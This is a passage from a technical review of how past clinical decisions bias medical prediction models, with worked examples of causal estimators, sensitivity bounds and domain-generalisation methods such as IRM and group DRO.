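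Dyagilev and Saria try to avoid the problem by not training on outcomes. Their method learns from pairs of patient states that a clinician or clinical guideline has ranked by severity, and it penalises scores that change sharply over short periods. In simulated data, it handled a change in treatment patterns better than methods trained on later events. However, it ranks severity and does not estimate a patient's risk of death without treatment.

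### An action appears among the inputs

*U → T and U → Y, with T among the features*

Here T is an action, such as ordering a test, and U is whatever worried the doctor. The action may predict the outcome even if it has no effect on the patient, because doctors take it when they are worried.

The largest study of these traces, *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), used records from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to find which of 272 types of laboratory test predicted survival about three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order was associated with survival, whatever the result. Patients with an order usually had lower survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, they had higher survival.

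Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients whose count at 4 p.m. was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The time between tests also predicted survival. After a normal result that came less than a day after another count, 78.9% of patients survived, compared with more than 95% after an abnormal result that came at least a year after the previous one.

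Across all the tests, Agniel and colleagues compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last test of the same type. For 174 tests, either kind of information improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and for 118 of these (68%) timing predicted survival better than the result did. The models were deliberately simple and considered one type of test at a time, so the 68% does not apply to a full hospital model. Some of the effect may also be biological, since certain blood values vary over the day. For white cell counts, whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the link between hour and survival.

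A missing value can carry the same information. In the pneumonia data, a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered an ordinary heart rate of 70, the model would be making a prediction in a range where it had no training data.

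Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily remove the traces of past decisions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to estimate missing values for 39 laboratory measurements. The paper acknowledges that its main model could still partly detect which tests doctors had ordered, and it reports control analyses that measured how much this contributed.

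Treatments can also be inputs to a model. The model in *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* gave high risk scores to patients with a prescription for a scopolamine patch, which doctors use to reduce airway secretions in people who are dying. The prescription is a sign that a doctor had already recognised that the patient was dying, not a cause of the death.

Photographs can show traces of past decisions, such as ink marks on skin. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole before removing it, so a model trained on such pictures can learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma and then flag a harmless mole that someone has circled. Chest drains in X-rays, covered in the section on testing what a model relies on, can mislead a model in the same way.

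Agniel and colleagues object to treating these traces as noise. An order at 4 a.m. reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the records. For 127 of the 210 tests with repeat measurements, the best model used both timing and results. An insurer can reasonably use these traces in a forecast as long as ordering habits stay the same, but they are less useful for advising the doctor who placed the order. *Behind the paper* discusses whether clinical models go beyond what clinicians already suspect. Developers can partly check this by fitting a model to which tests doctors ordered and when, without the results. If that model is nearly as accurate as the full one, much of the full model's accuracy may come from the doctors' own suspicions.

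### Outcomes exist only for the people someone selected

*X → S, U → S, X → Y and U → Y, with Y recorded only if S = 1*

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, bail records don't show what defendants kept in jail would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because an earlier decision determined who has a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

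More data of the same sort doesn't help if the decision-maker used information that the records lack. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. Fifty have family in court to support them, and 10% of these would commit a crime if released. The other fifty have no family there, and 40% of them would. The judge can see who has come, and releases all of the first fifty but only ten of the others. Nine of the 60 released defendants commit a crime, so the recorded risk is 15%. If everyone were released, the risk would be 25% for all 100 defendants and 40% for the 40 now in jail. A model trained on the records, with no column for family support, would predict 15% for every defendant.

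The early pneumonia projects trained models on inpatients to inform decisions about people who might stay at home, so their data lacked outcomes for those who did. Missing outcomes are easier to spot than outcomes changed by treatment because they appear as blanks, but the blanks disappear if someone deletes the incomplete rows.

Developers can also create such a selection themselves. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. They compared the amount of data in each record with the patient's grade on a standard health scale, where 1 means healthy and higher grades mean sicker. Patients in grade 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in grade 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore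 end up with an unusually sick group.

### The label contains an action

*D → A, D → L and A → L*

The label in the data (L) can depend on what doctors did about a disease (A) as well as on the disease itself (D). Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is the clearest case, because no single test identifies it. In *Objective Sepsis Surveillance Using Electronic Clinical Data*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues defined severe sepsis partly by orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. The patient also had to show signs of organ failure, which could be an abnormal laboratory value, the use of a ventilator or treatment with drugs that raise blood pressure.

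This definition was designed to track how common severe sepsis is, and was checked against 1,000 patients' charts. Used as a training label, a definition of this kind also misses patients whose sepsis no doctor suspects. They get no cultures or antibiotics, so they are labeled as not having sepsis, even though they would benefit most from a warning.

A label's timing can also be wrong. Many sepsis models train on the Sepsis-3 definition, which researchers usually apply to records by looking for cultures and antibiotics together with failing organs. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* (2025) reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read case descriptions and indicated when they would treat. Their answers differed from the Sepsis-3 onset times. A model could therefore predict its label well and still warn clinicians at the wrong time.

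An action that helps define the label is harder to spot when it is also an input. *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis* studied intensive-care patients with scarred lungs, and its feature-selection method picked antibiotics as an important predictor. The authors could not tell whether this reflected an effect of the drugs or an existing infection. If the label also used antibiotics as evidence of infection, a third explanation is that the model was partly predicting the label from information used to define it.

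Hospital readmission, which models are often trained to predict, is itself an action. Caruana and colleagues point out that some very elderly patients die at home and so are never readmitted. In a dataset that counts only readmissions, those deaths look like good outcomes.

### An earlier model shaped the records

*X → M → A → Y*

M is the output of a model or score that was already in use when the data accumulated. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. It involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so from 2020 to 2025 such patients go without it and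 die. A new model trained on records from those years predicts a 0% chance for such patients. The later section on monitoring covers retraining a model on its own effects.

Real records probably contain milder versions. Because British guidelines tied statins to QRISK estimates, anyone who builds a new heart-disease model from records of those years is also studying the effects of QRISK. The creatinine curve may be another case, since its peak coincides with a threshold in two older scores, although nobody has shown that the scores prompted the treatment. Auditors should therefore find out which scores, alerts and guidelines staff were using, when each one started, and whether anyone saved the outputs, because without them M is an unrecorded influence on treatment.

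### What dropping a column can fix

Dropping a column works best when the trace is a recorded action that the model uses as an input. Developers can leave out the scopolamine prescription or the hour of the test, and they can crop the ink from a photograph if it doesn't touch the mole. They then need to look for other columns that contain the same information. For example, a dying patient may also have a morphine order, and a gap in the laboratory results still shows that nobody ordered the test.

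Removing a column helps much less when the trace of past decisions is in the outcome. Without the asthma column, the model in the invented pneumonia example predicts the overall death rate of 10.86% for everyone, instead of 6% for asthmatics. This is closer to the asthmatics' 30% risk without intensive care, but only because the model can no longer distinguish them from other patients. The outcome column still records how asthmatics fared when nearly all of them had intensive care.

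The old error also returns if another feature can serve as a proxy for asthma. Suppose the records show inhaler prescriptions for 900 of the asthmatics, chosen at random, and for nobody else. The model will predict a risk of about 6% for people with inhaler prescriptions, so a hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% will send those 900 home. About 270 of them will die, compared with 54 under the old policy. The real pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, either of which could partly serve as a proxy for asthma.

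The other repairs that Caruana and colleagues list don't recover the missing outcomes either. In the invented example, retraining without the asthmatics would give them the other patients' 11.4% risk. Changing every asthmatic's outcome to death would stop the model from treating asthma as protective, but, as they admit, it confuses care with death. Editing the asthma term by hand in a readable model is more sensible, but the expert has to find the size of the increase outside the fitted model.

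The other ways past decisions enter the data need different remedies. Correcting for selective labels requires outcomes for some of the people the old policy turned away, or an assumption about what those outcomes would have been. A label that contains an action needs to be redefined, perhaps by having doctors review a sample of charts that includes patients nobody suspected of having the condition. Deleting an earlier model's score from the data doesn't remove its effects on treatment, and it makes those effects harder to trace.

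A column that doesn't belong in the final model may still be needed to estimate the effects of past decisions. In the invented example, an analyst who deleted the asthma column could not correct the confounded estimate of how much intensive care helps.

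## Estimating risk under a stated action

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia model want to estimate the risk of death without intensive care, E[Y(0) | X], and their records show who received intensive care. The records can't show Y(0), the outcome without intensive care, for the 960 asthmatics who received it. The developers have to estimate the risk for asthmatics in general from the 40 who didn't, and they need some reason to think that the 960 would have died at a similar rate without intensive care.

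### From the records to Y(0)

*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) sets out the assumptions that provide such a reason. Here, A = 1 means that a patient received intensive care, and A = 0 means that the patient didn't.

- Consistency: if a patient had A = 0, the recorded outcome Y is that patient's Y(0).
- Ignorability: among patients with the same features X, those with A = 0 and those with A = 1 have the same distribution of Y(0).
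- Overlap: patients with every combination of features had some chance of A = 0.

The target then follows in two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, A = 0] = E[Y | X, A = 0].

Ignorability justifies the first step, because it makes the untreated patients representative of everyone with the same features. Consistency justifies the second, which replaces a potential outcome with a recorded one. Overlap ensures that there are untreated patients with those features to average over. Where overlap fails, a prediction is pure extrapolation and can be arbitrarily wrong, as Tang, Feng and colleagues point out in *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2026).

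Consistency is the easiest of these to overlook. In hospital records, "no intensive care" usually means a bed on an ordinary ward, so the recorded 30% risk may not apply to patients who are sent home. Boyer and colleagues warn that such hidden versions of a treatment are particularly likely in data that hospitals collect passively. The calculations below assume that the risk is the same at home as on an ordinary ward.

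### Four estimators

The most direct method is to train a model only on untreated patients. Of the 40 untreated asthmatics, 12 died, so their estimated risk is 30%. Of the 8,100 other untreated patients, 972 died, which gives 12%. The estimate for asthmatics is much less precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%, compared with 11.3% to 12.7% for the others. The records contain 1,000 asthmatics, but this method excludes the 960 who were treated.

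A second method trains on all patients, includes treatment as an input and sets it to zero when predicting. This lets the model learn from treated patients too, but requires an assumption about how treatment and the other features combine. A standard logistic regression with one weight for asthma and one for intensive care assumes that intensive care multiplies everyone's odds of death (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by the same factor. Fitted to the invented table, it predicts a 13% risk for asthmatics without intensive care, when the true figure is 30%, because the 8,100 untreated patients without asthma outweigh the 40 with it. Adding a term that lets the effect of intensive care differ for asthmatics raises the estimate to 30%.

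The third method weights each untreated person by the inverse of their chance of being untreated. Call that chance e(X), and let 1(A = 0) equal 1 for an untreated person and 0 for anyone else. Then

E[1(A = 0) × Y / e(X) | X] = E[1(A = 0) × Y(0) | X] / e(X) = e(X) × E[Y(0) | X] / e(X) = E[Y(0) | X].

Consistency lets us write Y(0) for Y, ignorability lets us split the average of the product into a product of averages, and overlap keeps e(X) from being zero. An asthmatic had a 4% chance of going without intensive care, so each of the 40 who did gets a weight of 25. They stand for 1,000 people, and their 12 deaths become 300, or 30%. Other patients had a 90% chance, so each who went without it gets a weight of 1.11, and their 972 deaths become 1,080. The total is 1,380 deaths among 10,000 people, the same 13.8% we calculated in Section 1 for a population without any intensive care.

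Within a single group, weighting has no advantage over a simple average. It becomes useful when the final model has too few inputs to account for confounding, because the weights can draw on all the recorded features. However, a few people can dominate the result. One more death among the 40 would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

The fourth method combines an outcome model with the weights. Write μ(X) for the predicted risk without treatment. For each person, the developers calculate

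μ(X) + [1(A = 0) / e(X)] × (Y − μ(X))

and then average the results over people with the same features, or fit a model to them. The second term corrects the outcome model by its own errors on untreated people, scaled up to the whole group.

The regression that predicted 13% for untreated asthmatics implies about 5.2 deaths among the 40, but 12 died. With a weight of 25, the shortfall of 6.8 becomes about 169 deaths per 1,000, which raises the estimate from 13% to 30%. If the outcome model instead correctly predicts 30%, but the analyst mistakes the chance of being untreated for 10% and uses a weight of 10, the predicted and actual deaths are both 12. The wrong weight then multiplies zero, and the estimate stays at 30%. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is still correct when only one of the two, the outcome model or the weight, is wrong. If both were wrong here, it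 would return about 20%.

*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) shows that the error from these two models depends on the product of their separate errors, so two fairly good models can yield a very good estimate. The assumptions about the data are still necessary, even with more elaborate methods. Tang and colleagues, for example, train a neural network to summarise each patient in a way that predicts the outcome while revealing little about which treatment the patient received, and their method still requires consistency, overlap and ignorability.

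### When doctors saw something the records lack

Suppose that half of the 1,000 asthmatics have severe asthma and half have mild asthma, that 50% of the severe group and 30% of the mild group would die without intensive care, and that the records don't distinguish them. Doctors could tell them apart, and all 40 untreated asthmatics were mild cases. The records look exactly as before. All the methods that returned 30% still do, but the true risk is now

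0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%.

If the hospital sent every asthmatic home, 400 would die, 100 more than predicted.

Recording severity would reveal the problem but not solve it. The table would show that every severe asthmatic received intensive care, so there would be no overlap for that group. The developers could then report a risk for mild cases and decline to give one for severe cases.

Statisticians have long disagreed about how far extra features help. Dominitz and Manski quote Donald Rubin, who argued in 1977 that recording more background variables makes it safer to assume that they account for the difference between people with and without observed outcomes. Manski replied in 2007 that this has no general foundation, and that the assumption can hold for one set of variables and fail once the analyst adds another. This can happen when the added variable is caused by several others,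 because comparing people with the same value of it creates an association between those causes. Rubin's advice is right for severity, which influenced both the doctors and the outcome. Deciding which case applies takes knowledge of the hospital.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst can also make no assumption at all about the treated patients. Dominitz and Manski split the target into the part that the records show and the part they don't:

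E[Y(0) | X] = (share untreated × recorded risk among the untreated) + (share treated × unknown risk).

For asthmatics, the risk without intensive care is 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × r, where r is the risk that the 960 treated asthmatics would have faced without it. Since r can be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall risk is between 1.2% and 97.2%. The width of that range, 96 percentage points, equals the share of asthmatics who received intensive care, and more data of the same kind will not narrow it. For patients without asthma, only 10% of whom received intensive care, the range is 10.8% to 20.8%.

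These bounds are valid, but for asthmatics they are too wide to be of much use. The same arithmetic applies to opinion polls. Dominitz and Manski cite an American poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded, so without assumptions about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Sensitivity analysis takes a middle course. The analyst states how much the treated and untreated could differ, and calculates the resulting range of answers. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (2026) uses a model in which, for a yes-or-no outcome, this difference is an odds ratio. Suppose the treated asthmatics' odds of dying without intensive care were between one and two times those of the 40 untreated asthmatics, because doctors kept intensive care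 for sicker patients. Their risk r would then be between 30% and 46%, and the risk for all asthmatics would be between 30% and about 45.5%. That range contains the true 40% from the severity example, where the odds ratio is about 1.6. The range doesn't account for chance, which is also considerable with 40 patients.

Other analysts bound how far apart the two risks can be. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) bounds their ratio, and Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) bound their difference in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. Many older methods instead require the analyst to specify how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues find that harder to assess, because a judge or doctor made those decisions for reasons the analyst doesn't know. A loan also involves two such decisions, the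 bank's offer and the applicant's acceptance.

Rambachan and colleagues describe two kinds of data that can inform the choice of bound. One is a related outcome that is available for everybody, such as whether rejected loan applicants defaulted on other debts. The other is the random assignment of cases to decision-makers, since a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have jailed. Using loan applications to a large Australian bank, they found that plausible changes in the assumption altered which applicants appeared to be low or high risk enough to affect who would get credit.

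They also report a "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden confounding at which a conclusion no longer holds. In the pneumonia example, the hospital planned to send home anyone with a risk below 8%. For asthmatics to fall below that line, r would have to be under 7.1%, so the treated asthmatics' odds of dying without intensive care would have to be less than a fifth of those of the 40 who went without it. Doctors would have had to give intensive care to the asthmatics who needed it least. That could happen if most of the 40 were dying of something else and had declined intensive care, which someone can check by reading their charts. If the charts rule this out, the hospital should not send asthmatics home, even though their exact risk is uncertain and may be anywhere from 30% to the mid-forties.

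### Treatments that start later

Intensive care for pneumonia begins soon after the prediction, but a statin may be started five years into a ten-year follow-up because of a cholesterol test not done at the start. Starting treatment late in this way is the treatment drop-in described in the section on choosing which outcome to predict. As explained there, ending these patients' follow-up at the first prescription is inadequate.

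An invented example shows why, and how to repair it. In it, 1,000 people have the same features and are not on statins, and only disease in the second five years counts. At year five, 500 have high cholesterol and 500 don't. Without statins, 20% of the first group and 4% of the second would fall ill, an overall risk of 12%. Doctors now prescribe statins to 400 of the people with high cholesterol. If the developers drop these 400, they are left with 600 people, of whom 40 fall ill, a risk of 6.7%.

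Marginal structural models correct this with weights. Each person still untreated gets a weight equal to the inverse of their chance of having remained untreated, given everything recorded up to that point. If treatment could start at several visits, the developers multiply together the chances of remaining untreated at each visit. Here the 100 untreated people with high cholesterol had a 20% chance of staying off statins, so each counts five times. Their 20 cases become 100, the other group adds 20, and the risk is again 12%. The developers then fit a model to the weighted data using only features available at the start.

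The g-formula reaches the same answer by prediction. Let L be cholesterol at year five, and let A₀ and A₁ show whether someone took statins in the first and second five years. The risk of someone who never takes them is

E[Y(0,0) | X] = Σ P(L = l | X, A₀ = 0) × E[Y | X, L = l, A₀ = 0, A₁ = 0],

where the sum runs over the possible values l of cholesterol. In words, the developers predict how cholesterol would develop without statins, predict the risk at each level of cholesterol without statins, and average. That gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%.

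Ordinary regression gives biased estimates when some people take statins from the beginning, because their cholesterol at year five is partly a result of earlier treatment and partly a reason for later treatment. Adjusting for it removes some of the early statins' benefit from the estimate, but leaving it out causes confounding. Weighting and the g-formula avoid this problem, but they require ignorability and overlap at every visit. If guidelines are so strict that everyone with high cholesterol starts a statin, overlap fails because there are no untreated people with high cholesterol to compare them with.

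Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, proposed the weighted approach for clinical prediction models and illustrated it with simulations and the example of statins. Boyer and colleagues tried it on a cohort from six American communities. They followed 4,149 people with no history of statin use or cardiovascular disease for up to ten years, during which 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease. For one model, they ignored statins that people started during follow-up. For the other, they used the same inputs but stopped counting each person's follow-up once that person started statins, and weighted those who remained. In a check designed to represent a population without statins, the first model generally underestimated the risk.

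The size of that error is uncertain. The questionnaires didn't show exactly when people started statins, so Boyer and colleagues picked a random month between two examinations. They also measured the models' performance in several ways that should have agreed, and the results differed by two to three standard errors. They concluded that at least one of the supporting models, for starting statins or for falling ill, was probably wrong.

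### Borrowing from trials and earlier periods

When developers can't reliably estimate a treatment's effect from the records, they can use an estimate from a randomised trial. Section 2 described a group with a recorded ten-year risk of about 9.6%, half of whom soon started statins that cut their risk by a quarter. If the figure of a quarter comes from trials, and those who started statins are otherwise like the rest, developers can calculate the group's risk without treatment. The recorded risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 of the untreated risk, so the untreated risk is 9.6% / 0.875, or about 11%.

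Xu and colleagues applied this idea to a full prediction model by fixing the weight for statins at its trial value and letting each person's statin use change over time. In their commentary on that work, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia note that this approach removes the need to assume ignorability and overlap when estimating the drug's effect. Developers must instead assume that the effect in trial volunteers carries over to ordinary patients. The approach also ignores the uncertainty in the trial result and is hard to test. Xu and colleagues checked their model against outcomes they had adjusted with the same assumed effect, so the check could not show whether that effect was wrong.

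Importing an effect can also introduce error even when the effect is the same for every patient. Suppose a drug halves everyone's odds of an outcome, and that half of the patients have an untreated risk of 10% and half have 50%. With the drug, their risks fall to 5.3% and 33.3%. The average risk falls from 30% to 19.3%, which gives an odds ratio of 0.56, even though each patient's odds ratio is 0.5. A developer who takes 0.56 from a trial's overall result and puts it into a model that separates the two groups will understate the benefit. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, therefore require an effect estimated with the same features as the prediction model, unless the effect is measured on a scale that doesn't have this problem.

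They also describe how a model can count a treatment's benefit twice at the second visit. For example, a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts medication and later has a reading of 130. The model lowers the predicted risk for both the medication and the better reading, although the trial effect of the medication already includes the benefit of lower blood pressure. One solution is to keep entering 140, the last reading before treatment, but this becomes awkward with several treatments that act on several risk factors. For those cases, they start from an ordinary prediction at the first visit and use causal estimates only for changes after it. They tested these models on the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. Fixing many weights at causal values worsened the agreement between predicted and observed risks, with an average error of 0.005. Starting from an ordinary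 prediction reduced the error to 0.001.

Another source is a period when nobody received the new treatment. Everyone from that period went without it, so doctors' choices then can't have made these patients differ from those treated later. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, using synthetic data based on Dutch patients with head and neck cancer. They fitted a model to 750 patients who had conventional radiotherapy between 2007 and 2017, then applied it to 93 who later had proton therapy, a more precise kind of radiation. The model predicted that 47% of the 93 would have had trouble swallowing after conventional radiotherapy. After proton therapy, 25% did, which suggests a benefit of 22 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 31).

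But other things may change between the two periods. If doctors got better at planning conventional radiotherapy, the old model would predict too many complications and exaggerate the benefit of protons. Ignorability still matters, because the doctors chose which later patients received protons partly based on information the model lacked.

### Three methods on the same New Zealand patients

*Making predictions under interventions* compares several of these approaches on the PREDICT cohort of 453,451 people in New Zealand aged 30 to 74. Within five years, 15,577 of them were hospitalized with cardiovascular disease or died of it. The paper covers five changes: quitting smoking, lowering blood pressure without drugs, starting blood-pressure drugs, lowering cholesterol without drugs, and starting cholesterol drugs.

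They estimated the effect of each change in three ways. First, they altered the input of an ordinary prediction model, for example from "smoker" to "ex-smoker". Second, they used inverse-probability weighting on the 110,250 people who returned within two years, with further weights to account for who came back. Third, they took effects from published reviews. For the second and third methods, they multiplied each person's predicted risk by the estimated effect. The table shows the average relative risks, where 0.73 means a 27% reduction and anything above 1 means harm.

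| Change | Altered input | Weighting | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood-pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods give roughly similar estimates for smoking but opposite directions of effect for blood-pressure drugs. Among people with untreated high blood pressure, the median five-year risk was 3.91%. After starting drugs, it would be 3.93% using the altered input, 4.53% using weighting, and 2.85% using the published effect. The researchers consider an increase implausible and attribute it to confounding that remained after adjustment.

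The methods differ in their uncertainty as well as their estimates. With weighting, the 95% interval for the relative risk with blood-pressure drugs is 0.69 to 1.62, which includes both the published 0.73 and substantial harm. The intervals for all five weighted estimates include both the published effect and no effect. Few people made some of these changes. For example, only 2,019 of the 18,258 smokers who returned had quit. Altering the input can be worse because it can produce a precise but wrong estimate. When the researchers changed the input to indicate blood-pressure drug use without also lowering the blood pressure, the relative risk was 1.41, with an interval of 1.30 to 1.52.

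The published effects look most believable here, but nobody knows the true values for these patients. Some of the reviews measured a slightly different change, such as a fixed reduction in another type of cholesterol. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia recommend using imported effects alongside effects estimated from the records. A developer who made that comparison in this cohort would have had reason not to use the records alone to advise people about blood-pressure drugs.

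### Confounders that are missing at prediction time

Training data sometimes includes a confounder that the finished model can't use. Coston and colleagues call this runtime confounding and describe a case from child welfare. When someone phones a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to have the report investigated. The caller's allegations influence that decision, but the software can't process them in time to produce a score during the call. Race may have influenced past decisions too, and the agency doesn't want the model to use it.

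Developers often discard such columns before training, but then they can no longer correct for the confounding, as with the deleted asthma column in Section 3. Guessing the missing values at prediction time doesn't help either, because the guesses are based on features the model already has.

The remedy is to use the confounder in training and then average it out. Return to severe and mild asthma, and suppose the training records now include severity, but staff at the hospital door can't assess it. To restore overlap, suppose that 10 of the 500 severe cases went without intensive care and 5 died, while 30 of the 500 mild cases did and 9 died. A model trained on these 40 people without the severity column predicts 14 / 40, or 35%. The correct procedure has two stages:

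1. Fit a model to the untreated with all the features, including severity. It predicts 50% for severe cases and 30% for mild ones.
2. Use it to predict the untreated risk of all 1,000 asthmatics, and fit a second model to those predictions using only the features available at the door. Half are severe and half are mild, so it predicts 40% for an asthmatic.

The doubly robust version replaces the first-stage predictions with the corrected values from the earlier formula. The second model can be simpler than the first, so a hospital that needs a readable score can still use a complicated first model to prepare the data for it.

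Coston and colleagues tested all three approaches on more than 30,000 hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The models predicted whether a family would be offered services if the agency investigated. Discarding the allegations and race gave a mean squared error of 0.290, compared with 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one. The last two figures are within each other's margin of error, so nearly all of the gain came from keeping the confounders in training. The comparison assumes that race and the allegations account for all the remaining confounding. In their simulations, discarding the confounders sometimes worked best when there was little confounding and the models were imprecise for other reasons.

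A single predicted number doesn't show how much outcomes vary among people with the same model inputs. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, extend the approach to prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome under a chosen action for, say, 90% of new people. They predict outcomes for people in the original data who received that action and measure the error of each prediction. They then weight these errors to represent the new population and make the interval wide enough to cover 90% of the weighted errors. A doubly robust version of the calculation offers some protection against errors in the supporting models.

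In simulations with up to 15 confounders missing at prediction time, the method's intervals contained the true outcome close to the intended 90% of the time. A comparable method that ignored the missing confounders missed this target at every dataset size, and by more as more confounders were missing. The guarantee applies to the new population as a whole, so coverage may be lower for a particular kind of person. It also requires the features available for both the old and new populations to capture any differences between them that affect the outcome. The intervals suit continuous outcomes such as test scores or blood pressure, but they are less useful for binary ones, because a 90% interval for a patient with a 30% risk of death would have to include both survival and death.

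## Training for stability across sites and groups

The estimators in the previous section need records of who received treatment, which many datasets lack. Developers with data from several hospitals can instead keep only the patterns that hold at all of them. Patterns that come from the disease should appear at every hospital, unlike those that come from one hospital's scanners.

Researchers call this domain generalisation. A domain, or environment, is a source of data such as a hospital, a state or a year. Developers have no data from the domain where they will use the model, so they have to assume that something stays the same between the old domains and the new one (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). The methods rely on different assumptions about what stays the same.

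### What the methods minimise

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the records and minimises the total error. The alternatives are easier to describe if we split a model into two parts. The first, φ, turns a record into a set of summary numbers, and the second, f, turns those numbers into a prediction. R^e(f∘φ) is the model's average error in environment e.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses φ and f to

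minimise Σ R^e(f∘φ) over the training environments, subject to f being the best possible choice for φ in every one of them.

Suppose φ includes which scanner took an X-ray. At one hospital the scanner predicts pneumonia and at another it doesn't, so no single f can be the best at both. The constraint therefore forces φ to leave the scanner out.

A related method, V-REx, adds a penalty for uneven performance. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the V-REx objective as Σ R^e + β × Variance(R^e), where a larger β puts more weight on similar errors across sites or groups.

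Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks only at the group for which the model does worst. If θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and R_g(θ) for its average error in group g, the method chooses θ to

minimise max_g R_g(θ).

This protects against changes in the mix of groups. If a new population contains the same groups in proportions q_g, the model's error there is Σ q_g R_g(θ), which can't exceed the largest R_g(θ).

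### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of birds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 such pictures and two classifiers, one that uses only the background and one that uses only the bird.

| Group | Pictures | Accuracy from background | Accuracy from bird |
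|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. Here it is 0% for the classifier that uses the background and 90% for the one that uses the bird. ERM would select the background classifier because it makes fewer errors overall, while group DRO would select the bird classifier.

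Developers can also fix the problem with less computation by retraining only the last layer of a neural network, the part that corresponds to f. An ordinary network may already represent both the bird and the background in φ but give the background too much weight. Developers keep φ fixed and refit f on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from all four groups. The background doesn't predict the type of bird in that set, so its weight shrinks. This works only if φ has learned to recognise the birds.

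Both repairs usually require group labels, as Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) note about group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Their method needs no group labels but uses unlabelled data from the new domain. It also splits the network, training φ on all the data and fitting a separate last layer to each source, or to random subsamples if there is only one source. They report substantial improvements over existing methods on Waterbirds and two similar datasets.

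### When every hospital makes the same decision

In Waterbirds, the label is correct whatever the background, so more pictures of waterbirds on land teach a model to classify the birds without relying on the background. In the pneumonia records, however, the outcomes reflect the doctors' decisions.

Suppose a second hospital treats pneumonia exactly like the one in the invented example, so its recorded risks are also 6% for asthmatics and 11.4% for other patients. A model that predicts these risks is the best available at both hospitals, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Its errors are the same at both, so V-REx adds no penalty. Group DRO doesn't help either if the groups are asthmatics and everyone else, because the prediction with the lowest error for asthmatics is 6%. Refitting the last layer on equal numbers of deaths and survivals among asthmatics and other patients would only remove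 asthma's influence, much like deleting the asthma column. None of these methods produces the 30% risk that asthmatics face without intensive care.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that the real pneumonia data also came from many places, covering 78 hospitals in 23 American states. They attribute the asthma pattern to a policy that those hospitals shared. If they are right, a developer could have trained a model on 77 of the hospitals and tested it on the last without seeing anything wrong. National guidelines make such shared policies more likely.

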